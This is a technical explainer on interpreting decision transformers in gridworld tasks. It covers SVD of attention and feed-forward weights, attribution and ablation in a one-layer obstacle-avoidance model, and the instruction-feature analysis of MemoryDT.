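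The plain dot product is a better measure here than cosine similarity because it takes the vectors' lengths into account. MemoryDT's observation vectors began training with a length of about 0.32, and some grew much longer while others barely changed. Cosine similarity would give a short, nearly random vector the same weight as a long, trained one. However, even a long vector can represent a rare situation. One of MemoryDT's longest represents a ball on a square where no ball should appear unless the agent has moved it.

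Other tasks need different lists. If a robot model outputs continuous actions, each row of the last matrix gives something like the force on a joint instead of a logit. If images enter through a convolutional network, there is no finite list of observation vectors, so one would have to embed recorded frames and rank those.

### What a head writes

For an OV matrix, the adapted procedure is as follows:

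1. Multiply W_O by W_V and compute the SVD of the product.
2. For each term, take the dot products of the reading direction vᵢ with all input vectors, and draw the feature maps.
3. Take the dot product of the writing direction uᵢ with the unembedding row of each action, and subtract the average over actions.
4. Combine the two sides. If the head attends to a token x with weight A, the term adds A · sᵢ (vᵢ · x)(w_a · uᵢ) directly to the logit of action a.

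The average can be dropped because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Joseph accounts for this by using preference directions, the differences between the unembedding vectors of two actions, such as w_forward − w_right.

Interpreting a term requires the vectors on both sides and the matrix between them. In the one-layer model, Joseph found that the return vector r had a dot product of about 1.13 with forward minus right, and interpreted this as a push towards moving forward whenever a head attends to the return. But the head writes W_OV r, not r, and W_OV r may point in a different or even opposite direction. The number that measures the head's direct effect is (w_forward − w_right) · W_OV r.

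One could also skip SVD at this stage and tabulate every input's direct effect on every output, as Dar and colleagues did with pairs of words for GPT-2. For a MemoryDT head, this table has only seven rows and about 990 columns, or fewer than 7,000 entries, so a person can look at all of it as feature maps. If the only question is how a first-layer head directly affects the actions, the table is a complete answer.

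Unlike the table, SVD splits the head's operation into separate terms and keeps the parts of the output that affect no action directly but may matter to later layers. There are also few enough terms to label them all. MemoryDT has three layers of eight heads with 32 dimensions each, so its OV matrices have at most 768 terms in total. Labelling them would take a little over four hours at 20 seconds per term, which is roughly the speed at which people labelled GPT-2's directions.

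### A head in four dimensions

Take a model whose residual stream has width 4, with unit vectors e₁ to e₄ along the axes. The embedding of a key is e₁ and that of a ball is −e₁. A requested return of R enters as R e₃. The unembedding rows are e₂ for Left, −e₂ for Right and e₄ for Forward. One head has the OV matrix

M = 3e₂e₁ᵀ + e₄e₃ᵀ

This is already an SVD, with strengths 3 and 1. Comparing its directions with the two lists gives:

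| Strength | Reading: key | Reading: ball | Reading: return of 1 | Writing: Left | Writing: Right | Writing: Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first term makes the agent more likely to turn left for a key and right for a ball. If the head attends fully to a key, it writes 3e₂, which raises the logit of Left by 3 and lowers that of Right by 3. The difference, Left minus Right, therefore rises by 6 for a key and falls by 6 for a ball. The second term makes the agent more likely to move forward when the requested return is high. If the head attends fully to a return of 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the logit of Forward and doesn't change Left or Right.

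Now set both strengths to 2, so that M = 2e₂e₁ᵀ + 2e₄e₃ᵀ. The head still treats objects and returns separately, but a computer may describe it with these directions:

v₁ = (e₁ + e₃)/√2, u₁ = (e₂ + e₄)/√2

v₂ = (e₁ − e₃)/√2, u₂ = (e₂ − e₄)/√2

Multiplying out 2u₁v₁ᵀ + 2u₂v₂ᵀ gives the same matrix M, but the first term now responds to a key and to a high return, and it promotes both Left and Forward. The head has no rule for keys when the requested return is high, although someone who read the first term alone might conclude that it does. For a key, the first term writes e₂ + e₄ and the second writes e₂ − e₄, so the Forward parts cancel.

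Deleting a term would not expose the mistake. Without the first term, a key shifts Left minus Right by 2 instead of 4 and also lowers Forward by 1, so the deletion affects both turning and moving forward, as the false rule would predict. It is better to check the gaps between singular values first and treat terms with nearly equal values as a group. Researchers can rotate the directions within such a group until they line up with known embeddings, but the matrix does not determine which rotation they choose.

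### Where a head attends

Word lists for GPT-2's QK matrices were mostly unreadable. A decision transformer's QK matrices can also be analyzed by token type, because its tokens are all returns, observations or actions. One can split the attention scores into nine blocks, such as observation attending to return or action attending to observation, and examine each separately.

MemoryDT's attention patterns suggest the split is natural. In one first-layer head, with a requested return of 0.90, observation and action tokens attended to the first observation of the episode, while return tokens did not. When Joseph changed the requested return to 0, observations still attended to the first observation, but later return and action tokens attended to one particular return token.

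That last detail shows why the time-step vectors belong on the input list. MemoryDT's task gives reward only at the end of an episode, so every return token has the same value. In the first layer, only the time-step vectors can make a head attend more to one return token than to another.

The block for observations attending to return has one score, Eᵀ W_QK r, for each of the 980 observation entries E, so one set of feature maps shows the whole block. The requested return multiplies each score. The block for observations attending to observations has 980 × 980 pairs of entries, so SVD should help more there. Each term in its decomposition consists of two feature maps, one for the observation that attends and one for the observation it attends to. For example, a term could connect a wall straight ahead now with a key beside the agent at the start.

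The model predicts the action at the position of the observation token, so in the last layer only the three blocks in which an observation attends can affect the prediction.

Within a block, only differences between the attended tokens count, because the softmax ignores any amount added to all the scores of one attending token. Suppose the small head above, with its original strengths of 3 and 1, has W_QK = 2e₁e₃ᵀ and chooses between the return token and the observation itself. (The usual division by √d_head is left out.) With a key in view and a requested return of 0.9, attending to the return scores 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8, and attending to the observation scores 0. With a ball in view, the first score is −1.8. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the OV matrix turns the weights into logits:

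| In view | Requested return | Attention to return | Left minus Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Ball | 0.9 | 0.14 | −5.15 | 0.13 |
| Key | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 0 |

In the whole head, a higher requested return weakens the turn towards Left for a key and strengthens the turn towards Right for a ball, because it changes how much attention the observation receives. This is not visible in the OV matrix alone, where the return affects only Forward, and keys and balls have equal and opposite effects. A label based on OV singular vectors therefore describes the head's effect at a given attention weight, and the same inputs can change that weight through the QK matrix.

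### Feed-forward layers

The procedure covers only half of the singular vectors of each feed-forward matrix. One can compare the reading directions of W_in with the input vectors, and the writing directions of W_out with the actions. The other singular vector in each term is a pattern over neurons, and there is no list of known vectors to compare it with.

The directions u and −u are also less interchangeable in W_out than in an OV matrix, because GeLU, the nonlinearity in MemoryDT, never outputs less than about −0.17. If the neuron pattern of a W_out term has only positive entries, the layer can write a large amount along u but almost nothing along −u. The term would then suppress an action that scores high only for −u, and almost never promote it.

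Joseph did a version of the W_out comparison with neurons in place of singular vectors, using a measure called congruence that Joseph Miller and Clement Neo had introduced for GPT-2. Congruence is the dot product of a neuron's output vector with the unembedding of a word or, here, an action. In MemoryDT, the number of neurons congruent with Left, Right and Forward grew from layer to layer, as did the strength of their congruence. One would expect this if later layers turn information about the board into a choice of action, but congruence alone can't show when the neurons are active.

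Callum McDougall suggested comparing the input directions of neurons with the directions of the OV circuit, and Joseph planned to do so for the one-layer model. With SVD, one would multiply a head's writing direction u by W_in to find how much each neuron's input changes per unit that the head writes along u. This could show which neurons amplify a head's output and which counteract it.

### Layer normalisation

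Joseph's one-layer model has no layer normalisation, but MemoryDT does. Before each layer, the model subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. With C for the subtraction of the mean, G for the diagonal matrix of gains and b for the constants, an OV matrix M produces

(1/σ) M G C x + M b

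The matrix to decompose is therefore M G C, whose singular vectors can differ from those of M. The writing side needs the same correction because there is another normalisation before the unembedding.

The remaining factor, 1/σ, multiplies every term equally, so it preserves their signs and relative sizes for a given token. Comparisons between tokens are less reliable because σ varies. An observation with several long object vectors has a larger σ, so each object contributes less than its feature map indicates. Adding an irrelevant object to the board can therefore weaken the response to a relevant one.

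Layer normalisation also makes the model's response to the return-to-go nonlinear. If the return token consisted of R r alone, dividing by its spread would remove R, and requested returns of 0.3 and 0.9 would give the first layer identical inputs. The inputs differ only because the token also contains other parts, such as the time vector. If these parts add up to a vector perpendicular to r and equally long, and we ignore the mean and the gains, the normalised component along r is proportional to R/√(R² + 1). This is 0.67 for a return of 0.9 and 0.87 for a return of 1.8, so doubling the requested return raises the component by less than a third. In a model with layer normalisation, v · r therefore gives the sign of a term's response to the return but not a constant rate.

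### Directions that affect no action directly

A more serious limit is the small number of actions. A writing direction u has no direct effect on the logits if w_a · u = 0 for every action a. With seven actions and a stream of width 256, this gives seven equations in 256 unknowns, so the directions that satisfy them form a subspace of at least 249 dimensions. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, six of which are independent, so a subspace of at least 250 dimensions has no direct effect on the action probabilities. GPT-2 medium has far more tokens than the 1,024 dimensions of its stream, so every direction can directly affect its logits.

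Each MemoryDT head can write in up to 32 dimensions, and at least 25 of them have no direct effect on any logit. SVD does not separate the terms that affect actions from those that don't, so a typical writing direction will have a small component in the action space and a large one outside it.

With only seven actions, the projection is easy to overread, because even a random vector will favour one of them. A list of twenty words about journalism is unlikely to arise by chance, but a direction that favours Forward could easily do so. It is more informative to measure how much of a direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the seven unembedding rows. For a random direction, the average is 7/256, or 2.7%. A writing direction with 40% there probably affects the action logits directly. One with 3% may still be essential, but its effect would have to pass through later layers.

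To follow a signal into a later layer, one can use what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix. If a first-layer OV term writes along uᵢ with strength sᵢ and a second-layer OV term reads along vⱼ with strength sⱼ, the connection between them has strength sᵢ (vⱼ · uᵢ) sⱼ, before attention weights are applied. Each layer of MemoryDT has up to 256 OV terms, so there are up to 65,536 such pairs between the first two layers, which a computer can rank almost instantly. The top-ranked pairs still need testing, because a strong connection carries nothing if the heads never attend to the right tokens.

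The method in *Beyond Components* could narrow the search. For language models, it learns a mask that keeps as few singular directions as possible while reproducing the model's original behaviour. Training the mask to reproduce a decision transformer's action probabilities would pick out the directions that affect those probabilities, directly or indirectly.

The final feed-forward layer does not have this problem, because no later layer can use what W_out writes there. Any part of its output outside the action space can therefore affect the action only by changing σ.

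### Decisions that depend on two inputs

MemoryDT's task shows another limit. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start and must later turn towards the matching object at the end of a corridor. Let a be +1 if the first object is a key and −1 if it is a ball. Let b be +1 or −1 for the two possible arrangements at the end, labelled so that the agent should turn right if a and b are equal and left if they differ. The correct turn is then an "exclusive or" function of a and b, and neither input alone helps predict it.

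With fixed attention weights, an OV matrix adds up separate contributions, so its effect on Left minus Right has the form

D(a, b) = c + pa + qb

The two cases in which the agent should turn right give D(1, 1) + D(−1, −1) = 2c, and the two in which it should turn left give D(1, −1) + D(−1, 1) = 2c. The first sum must be negative and the second positive, so no choice of c, p and q works. No OV matrix can therefore contain this decision, however clear its singular vectors are.

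A QK matrix multiplies two inputs, and a term with the score (u · xᵢ)(v · xⱼ) could well compute ab. But its output is an attention score, and the model needs an OV matrix to turn that score into a preference for an action.

A feed-forward layer can make the decision with two neurons. The first outputs max(0, a + b), the second outputs max(0, −a − b), and each adds its output to the logit of Right. Together they add |a + b|, which is 2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. If the rest of the model gives Left a constant advantage of 1, the agent always makes the correct turn.

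The matrices of this layer are

W_in = rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), W_out = (1, 1)

The SVD of W_in has one term with nonzero strength, which reads the sum of a and b. The SVD of W_out also has one term, which writes Right. Both descriptions are correct, but neither contains the rule. Multiplying the matrices as if the layer were linear gives W_out W_in = (0, 0), which wrongly implies that the two inputs have no influence on the turn, when in fact they determine it completely.

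One can see the rule only by examining the neurons together with their nonlinearity. An alternative is to build the layer to multiply its inputs explicitly, so that decomposing the weights can reveal such combinations. Researchers tried this in 2024 on a maze-solving agent.

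## Early 2023: a one-layer decision transformer that avoids obstacles

The one-layer gridworld model is small enough that a person can view most of its input weights as images. Joseph Bloom built it in early 2023 as a final project for ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, after Paul Colognese suggested the topic. He chose one output direction in advance, forward minus right, and measured how much each part of the model contributed in that direction, instead of using SVD.

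### The task and the model

In the Dynamic Obstacles task, an agent has to cross a walled room to a green goal square while balls move at random. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Dynamic Obstacles*, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). Hitting a ball ends the episode with a reward of −1, and running out of time gives 0. Joseph writes that walking into a wall also gives a reward of −1. Because a return of exactly 1 is impossible, he used 0.90 as the high requested return, which corresponds to reaching the goal in a ninth of the time allowed.

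For training data, Joseph trained a reinforcement learning agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and saved the trajectories it produced while learning, which included both failures and successes. He thought sampling several agents of known quality would be cleaner, but his method was quicker. One reader had tried the cleaner method on a small game, mixing a skilled agent's moves with random ones. That reader's model copied the skilled agent when the requested return was 1 and chose evenly among the actions when it was 0.

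Joseph tried models with zero to two layers, widths of 32 to 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The most reliable one had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one time step. In the project's documentation, Joseph gives a command for training a model of this size, with 256 neurons in the feed-forward layer, on an 8 by 8 grid.

With a single time step, the model predicts the action at the state token, which can attend only to itself and the return token. One number, the share of attention that goes to the return token, therefore describes what a head attends to.

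Besides layer normalisation, Joseph removed the tanh functions that the original design applies to its embeddings. He also kept training the model long after the loss had stopped falling, so that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, had time to favour a simpler solution. He had some evidence that the model played well long before he could interpret it. Models trained only for performance may therefore be harder to interpret.

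### How the requested return changes behaviour

Joseph ran 500 simulated episodes for each of a range of requested returns. The average return roughly matched the request at −1, 0 and close to 1. Between those values, the plot of average return against requested return was S-shaped, and a request of 0.3 produced an average of about 0.8. The training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones.

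Joseph also blamed the moving obstacles, which make it hard to finish in a precise number of steps. A commenter objected that the obstacles' randomness should average out over many episodes. Joseph agreed that it would with unlimited data, but suspected that the sparse examples and the small loss for finishing at the wrong time provided only a weak training signal for learning the relationship.

The agent behaves differently at each of the three well-matched requests. At −1, it avoids the goal and walks into obstacles, but it doesn't seem to walk into walls, even though that would also earn −1. At 0, it avoids walls, obstacles and the goal, and waits for the time to run out. (Elsewhere Joseph says that the model avoids obstacles only above about 0.2 or 0.3, which doesn't quite fit this.) At 0.90, it avoids walls and obstacles and enters the goal.

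Oskar Hollinsworth asked whether the model at −1 was just the model at 1 with an added bias towards turning left. Joseph replied that the two behave differently. A constant bias towards Left would make the agent less likely to move forward everywhere, whereas the real agent becomes less likely to enter the goal and more likely to hit obstacles. Hollinsworth also asked why the model generally prefers some turns over others. Joseph thought that the PPO agent had happened to succeed by going clockwise, and that clockwise movement then dominated the training data.

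### Adding up the contributions

To find out which parts of the model cause these behaviours, Joseph split its preference for forward over right into one contribution per part, a method called attribution to a preference direction. With d = w_forward − w_right, and apart from constant bias terms,

d · x_final = d · (state embedding) + d · (time vector) + d · (head 0) + d · (head 1) + d · (MLP)

The total is the logit of forward minus the logit of right, which equals the natural logarithm of P(forward)/P(right). If it is 0.69, forward is twice as likely as right. Each term on the right-hand side is one part's direct contribution. Joseph built an app that showed these contributions while he played the game, so he could steer the agent up to a ball or the goal and watch them change.

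The forward-minus-right direction leaves out the third action, left. Joseph found that the logits of left and right rose and fell together, so this direction still captures most of the choice between moving forward and turning.

The sum can also mislead because the feed-forward layer takes the heads' output as part of its input. If the feed-forward layer amplifies a head's output, attribution assigns the increase to that layer, although the increase would disappear without the head. Ablating the head measures its direct effect and its effect through the feed-forward layer together.

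### Removing one part at a time

Joseph replaced the output of one part of the model at a time with that part's average output, so that it no longer responded to the current situation. Replacing the output with zero gave similar results. He described one example for each of the three parts, and in all three examples the intact model assigned a probability of about 0 to moving forward.

When the requested return was −1 and the goal was directly below the agent, ablating head 0 raised the probability of entering the goal to 0.48, compared with 0.24 for right and 0.28 for left. When the requested return was 0.90 and an obstacle was ahead, ablating head 1 raised the probability of hitting the obstacle to 0.9. When the requested return was −1 and the agent was approaching the goal from the left, ablating the feed-forward layer raised the probability of entering the goal to 0.88.

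The heads seem only to discourage actions. Head 0 does not encourage the agent to enter the goal at positive returns, and head 1 does not encourage it to hit obstacles at −1. Different parts of the model make the agent avoid the goal depending on which side it approaches from, so the model has apparently not learned one general rule for avoiding it. When the agent approaches from the left, the feed-forward layer can't fully explain the avoidance, because information about the return can reach that layer only through a head. Joseph did not work out which head.

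Joseph and a commenter were both surprised that the ablations gave such clear-cut results. Joseph saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models and suggested measuring more precisely how localised the behaviours were. Testing a few board positions can show that a part of the model matters in those positions, but not how often it matters in general.

### Why walls need no attention head

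The state embedding already favours some actions before any head has added information about the return. Minigrid describes each square of the agent's 7 by 7 view with three numbers, for object, colour and door state, and Joseph fed these numbers directly into a linear layer. For the square in front of the agent, each unit of the object number adds 0.27 to forward minus right, and each unit of the colour number subtracts 0.742. The codes, which Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists, then give:

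| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 = 0.27 |
| Wall (grey) | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle (blue ball) | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.14 |
| Goal (green) | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

The embedding strongly discourages walking into walls and mildly encourages entering the goal, but an obstacle has almost the same effect as an empty square. This contribution is the same for every requested return, which probably explains why the agent avoids walls even when it should fail.

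The apparent wall detector mostly detects colour. Red has the code 0, so a red wall would contribute +0.54, more than an empty square. All walls in this room are grey, so training never penalised the model for relying on colour.

The table covers only one of 49 squares, and many others also push the model towards forward or right, in a pattern that looked noisy to Joseph. He connected this with the "diversity hypothesis" from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of an agent with a convolutional network. Under this hypothesis, interpretable features arise only if the training situations are varied enough. Here the goal is always green and in the same corner, and the walls adjoin each other, so the model can infer what lies ahead from many squares.

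### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

The embedding barely responds to obstacles, so another part of the model must respond to them. Joseph traced this response through head 1's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes.

For the square ahead, the QK weights on the return token are −0.244 per unit of object code and −0.217 per unit of colour code. The OV weights, which give the effect on the forward logit when the head attends fully to the state, are −0.864 and 0.168. The same arithmetic as before gives:

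| Square ahead | QK: score for attending to the return | OV: effect on the forward logit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

When an obstacle appears, the score for the return token falls and head 1 attends more to the state. The head then writes a vector from the state that lowers the forward logit, and the feed-forward layer amplifies the effect. The OV output is nearly the same for a wall as for an empty square, so head 1 and the embedding both contribute to avoiding the obstacle.

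Joseph saw a second reason why the shift in attention holds the agent back. The return embedding has a dot product of 1.13 with forward minus right, but only about −0.16 with right minus left. Joseph took this to mean that a head attending to a return of 0.90 pushes the agent forward by up to 0.9 × 1.13 ≈ 1.0, and loses this push when it attends to the state instead. His estimate leaves out the OV matrix, but the explanation doesn't depend on the estimate, because replacing an empty square with an obstacle lowers the head's OV output for forward by up to 4.0.

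The QK weights also suggest why the circuit stops working when the requested return is −1. The requested return multiplies the part of the attention score that comes from the return vector. If the weights in the table describe this part, their signs flip at −1, and an obstacle then shifts attention away from the state and towards the return. Joseph did not test this explanation, nor did he test the QK and OV steps separately, which could be done by holding the head's attention fixed while an obstacle appears. He called the study "proof of concept (and practice!)" rather than rigorous evidence, and thought its success was only weak evidence that the approach would work on more complicated decision transformers.

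The circuit does not explain why the agent enters the goal at a requested return of 0.90. At that return, head 1 suppresses forward more for the goal than for an obstacle, by up to 1.9, while the embedding favours the goal by only 1.3. The comparison is rough because the first number is for the forward logit alone and the second is for forward minus right. Other squares, head 0 or the feed-forward layer must make up the difference.

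### How numbering the objects shaped the weights

Head 1 reacts to the goal because the input represents each type of object as a single number. A ball is 6 and a goal is 8, so a linear layer responds to a ball three quarters as strongly as to a goal. Joseph had left the objects as numbers for simplicity and later regretted it.

The algebra shows how tight the restriction is. Let a be the weight on the object code and b the weight on the colour code. Compared with an empty square, a wall changes the output by a + 5b, an obstacle by 5a + 2b, and the goal by 7a + b. Two weights can't set three values independently, and eliminating a and b gives

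goal ≈ 1.48 × obstacle − 0.39 × wall

To discourage the agent from hitting obstacles and encourage it to enter the goal, this square must therefore discourage walls at least 3.8 times as strongly as obstacles, and the embedding does so. Head 1 hardly reacts to walls, so it has to suppress the forward action about 1.5 times as strongly for the goal as for an obstacle.

Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Joseph fixed this by showing the model the final steps of trajectories more often. A commenter saw the episode as an example of how reward shapes a model without the model necessarily learning to pursue reward. Joseph agreed and added that the encoding could make a model better at imitating some agents than others.

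SVD would not have removed the restriction. Any reading direction has one number per square, and its response to an object there is 6 times that number for a ball, plus a colour term, and 8 times that number for a goal. The direction's feature map shows these numbers, which are the same for all objects, so a dark square does not mean that the direction detects any particular object.

The map can also be blank for reasons unrelated to the task's logic. This room has no doors, so the door-state input is always 0, and regularisation shrank its weights to around 10⁻³⁸.

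Joseph partly blamed the numbering for the first model's poor match between requested and achieved returns at positive values. He later gave MemoryDT the usual remedy, one-hot encoding, which uses separate yes-or-no inputs. However, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* reports a similarly poor match for MemoryDT, which also failed to learn how the return depends on the time taken. The tasks differ, but this suggests that the numbering was not the main cause.

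Neither encoding indicates which squares are neighbours. Hollinsworth had asked whether the model could still detect which positions are close together once the grid became a flat list. Joseph believed it could, but a linear layer has separate weights for every square, so the model would have to learn this from the data. In the same reply, he said he had repeated the study with a better encoding and found mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

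## 2023: the instruction feature in MemoryDT

MemoryDT is the three-layer decision transformer that Joseph Bloom built after the one-layer obstacle model. In October 2023, he and Jay Bailey published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. They looked for directions in the model's residual stream that represent facts about the game. They found a direction for the first object the agent sees, used it to predict which inputs would fool the model, and tested those inputs.

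### The Memory task

The agent starts in a small room beside a key or a ball and has to go down a narrow hallway to the matching object at the split. According to the task's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Memory*, success earns the same time-dependent reward as in Dynamic Obstacles. Choosing the wrong object or running out of time earns 0. The best run takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn and one more step. Bloom and Bailey put its return at 0.892, which is consistent with a limit of 50 steps.

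They call the first object the instruction and the two objects at the split the targets. Only two facts change between episodes, the identity of the instruction and the order of the targets:

| Instruction | Left target | Right target | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

This is the exclusive-or described earlier. It makes the task convenient for experiments because changing either fact always changes the correct turn, so altering the model's representation of either one should visibly affect its action.

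The agent's 7 by 7 view moves and turns with it. In (x, y) coordinates that start at (0, 0) in the top left, the agent is always at (3, 6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start, the instruction is directly to its left at (2, 6), and the targets are four rows ahead at (1, 2) and (5, 2). Four steps later, the targets are at (1, 6) and (5, 6), and the instruction is out of sight. The model then has to retrieve the instruction from an earlier observation, which is still within its context of nine time steps.

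The instruction can also appear on other squares. It appears at (0,5) if the agent takes three steps and turns left, and at (4,2) if the agent walks to the split and turns around. A key has a separate embedding vector for each of these squares, and the architecture does not encode that the vectors refer to the same key.

### Two versions of one agent

To get training data, Bloom took a recurrent network from BabyAI, a research platform for gridworld agents, and trained it with PPO until it solved the task reliably. He then recorded 24,000 episodes, one third at a sampling temperature of 1 and two thirds at 5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax. If the best action's logit is 5 higher than another's, the best action is about 148 times as likely at temperature 1 but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The episodes sampled at temperature 5 therefore contain many mistakes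 and some recoveries from them.

MemoryDT learned to imitate this mixture, and Bloom calls it an agent simulator. The requested return is an imperfect hint about which version of the agent to imitate, because the erratic version sometimes succeeds.

### One routine and one exception

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes what Bloom saw in an app he built, in which a person moves the agent and watches the model's preferences change. At a requested return of 0.90, the model walks to the split, turns towards the matching target and steps forward, with high confidence in each action. At 0 it does the same but turns the other way. The only real decision is which way to turn, and if a person turns the agent against the model's preference, the model carries on forward.

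At a requested return of 0, the model's predictions are also less confident, especially once the agent has left the usual path. The model gives some probability to useless actions such as "drop" and "done", which it never does at 0.90. The recurrent agent had learned these actions because PPO gave it a small bonus for behaving randomly, and sampling at temperature 5 made them more common.

The model departs from its usual behaviour in one of the four layouts, where the instruction is a key and the key is the left target. At a requested return of about 0.9, neither turn is clearly more probable at the split. If the model always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again to face the key and collects the reward. Bloom calls this the "look back". Yet at a requested return of 0 in the same layout, the model turns right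 towards the ball 88% of the time, so it seems able to identify the wrong target without looking back. Bloom found this puzzling and did not explain it.

### Tracing the decision

Bloom first used activation patching to try to find the parts responsible. This involves running the model on two inputs that differ in a single respect, copying one part's activation from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the second run's output moves toward the first's. He measured the output as the logit of left minus the logit of right.

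In the look-back layout, changing the instruction from a key to a ball moved this measure from −0.066, almost no preference, to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. Patching showed that information about the instruction moves directly from the first observation to the position where the model predicts the turn.

Changing the requested return in the same layout moved the measure from −0.066 to −5.096. Here, restoring the output of the second feed-forward layer recovered 0.87 of the difference, and restoring the output of the third recovered nothing. Bloom thought this looked weird and that he might have made a mistake. (He also gives the requested return behind the −0.066 as 0, but the model is undecided at 0.90, not at 0, so he has probably swapped the two labels.)

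Congruence, the match between neurons' output vectors and the actions' unembedding vectors, rises with depth. The third feed-forward layer has the most neurons aligned with Left, Right and Forward, but if the patching result is right, it played no part in restoring the effect of the return. A congruent neuron may not fire in a given decision, or it may fire equally in both runs. Bloom suggested tracking congruence during training, but thought this practical only in a small model because the number of neuron-output pairs grows quickly with model size.

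Bloom later wrote on Manifund, where donors funded the work, that he and Bailey had several negative results when looking for circuits before their October post. One reason was that the model's processing was spread over many parts. The embeddings were easier to analyze because no attention or nonlinearity comes before them.

### Which embeddings point the same way

MemoryDT has 980 observation vectors, one for each yes-or-no input. The longest were mostly those for keys, balls and the colour green. Bloom and Bailey measured the cosine similarity between the key and ball vectors, plotted the results as a heatmap, and used a clustering algorithm to reorder its rows so that similar vectors were next to each other.

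A key and a ball can never be on the same square at once, and their vectors for that square often pointed in roughly opposite directions. Objects that occur together, such as a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2), had similar vectors.

Bloom and Bailey imagined gradient updates pushing and pulling the vectors, but knew of no precise account of the process. The way MemoryDT builds its observation token provides part of an account for objects that occur together. The token is a plain sum, so every vector in it receives the same gradient on a given training example. Two vectors whose objects always appeared together would receive identical updates, and after training would differ only because of their random starting values.

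Those starting values can still affect how closely two trained vectors align. Two random vectors in 256 dimensions are almost perpendicular. If both start with a length of 0.32 and receive the same updates until they reach a length of 0.8, their cosine similarity is about (0.8² − 0.32²)/0.8² = 0.84. Exactly opposite updates would give −0.84. Bloom and Bailey wondered why their key and ball vectors were not more exactly opposite and suggested that the model needed more training. The starting values are another possible reason, because weight decay did not apply to these vectors and so did not shrink them.

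More recently, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in small networks that compress and reconstruct their input. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they trained such networks on twelve features whose correlations formed a ring. With very few dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, with correlated ones side by side. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. On real text, related words clustered when compression was strong or when training used weight decay. Their explanation is that correlated features can share a direction because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

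That could explain the targets, but not a third pattern in MemoryDT, the similarity between the vectors for keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2). The instruction occupies only one of these squares in any observation, so these keys don't occur together, though they all call for the same choice at the split. Bloom and Bailey inferred that an object's implications for the agent's actions also shape the geometry, and this cluster is their best evidence.

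### PCA on a handful of vectors

Bloom and Bailey first ran PCA on all the embeddings together and learned little. They then used the clusters and their knowledge of where the agent can stand to pick out small groups of vectors, and ran PCA on each group.

The embedding vectors are columns of a learned matrix, so PCA on some of them decomposes part of the model's weights, though not the attention or feed-forward matrices. This analysis also depended on people who knew the game to choose about eight of the 980 columns, a choice that Millidge and Black did not need to make for GPT-2.

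The instruction group consisted of keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). The instruction appears at (4,3) if the agent turns round after three steps. Two components explained 85.12% of the variance. The first separated keys from balls regardless of position, and Bloom and Bailey named it the instruction feature. They attribute 60% of the variance to it, but in that passage they count six vectors, while two objects at each of four squares make eight, so it is unclear whether the two percentages describe the same set.

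Two principal components explain a sizable share of the variance in a small set of vectors even when the vectors are unrelated. The share is 2/7, or 29%, for eight vectors of equal length and 40% for six. The observed 85% is well above both figures, but Bloom and Bailey chose these vectors because they were strongly aligned or opposed, so PCA was bound to find a dominant direction.

The first component's feature map is more persuasive because it covers keys and balls on all 49 squares, including those left out of the PCA. The instruction feature was present to varying degrees on many squares where the agent might see the instruction, and the key and ball values on the same square tended to be similar in size and opposite in sign. The model had apparently learned one direction for "the instruction is a key" and included some of it in many separate embeddings.

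For the targets, they used keys and balls at (1,2), (5,2), (1,6) and (5,6), and two components explained 83.69% of the variance. The first reflects the order of the targets as seen from the start, and the second reflects their order as seen from the split. A key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2) indicate the same order, so they fall on one side of the first component, while a ball at (1,2) and a key at (5,2) fall on the other. The first component's feature map also shows faint traces at (1,3) and (1,4), where the left target appears during the agent's first two steps.

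MemoryDT thus represents the targets differently from the instruction. Its directions for the two views of the targets are nearly perpendicular, although both views carry the same fact. Researchers call this isotropic superposition, in which directions are spread out, reducing interference between them. The instruction vectors are an example of anisotropic superposition, in which related features lie close together. Bloom and Bailey saw a slight hint of a common direction for the targets too, and suspected that longer training would have made it clearer.

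### The component they could not interpret

Bloom and Bailey could not match the second component of the instruction group to any fact they could name. It distinguished between the view from the start and the look-back view, but with opposite signs for keys and balls. They suspected that PCA had missed a real feature because it can return only perpendicular directions.

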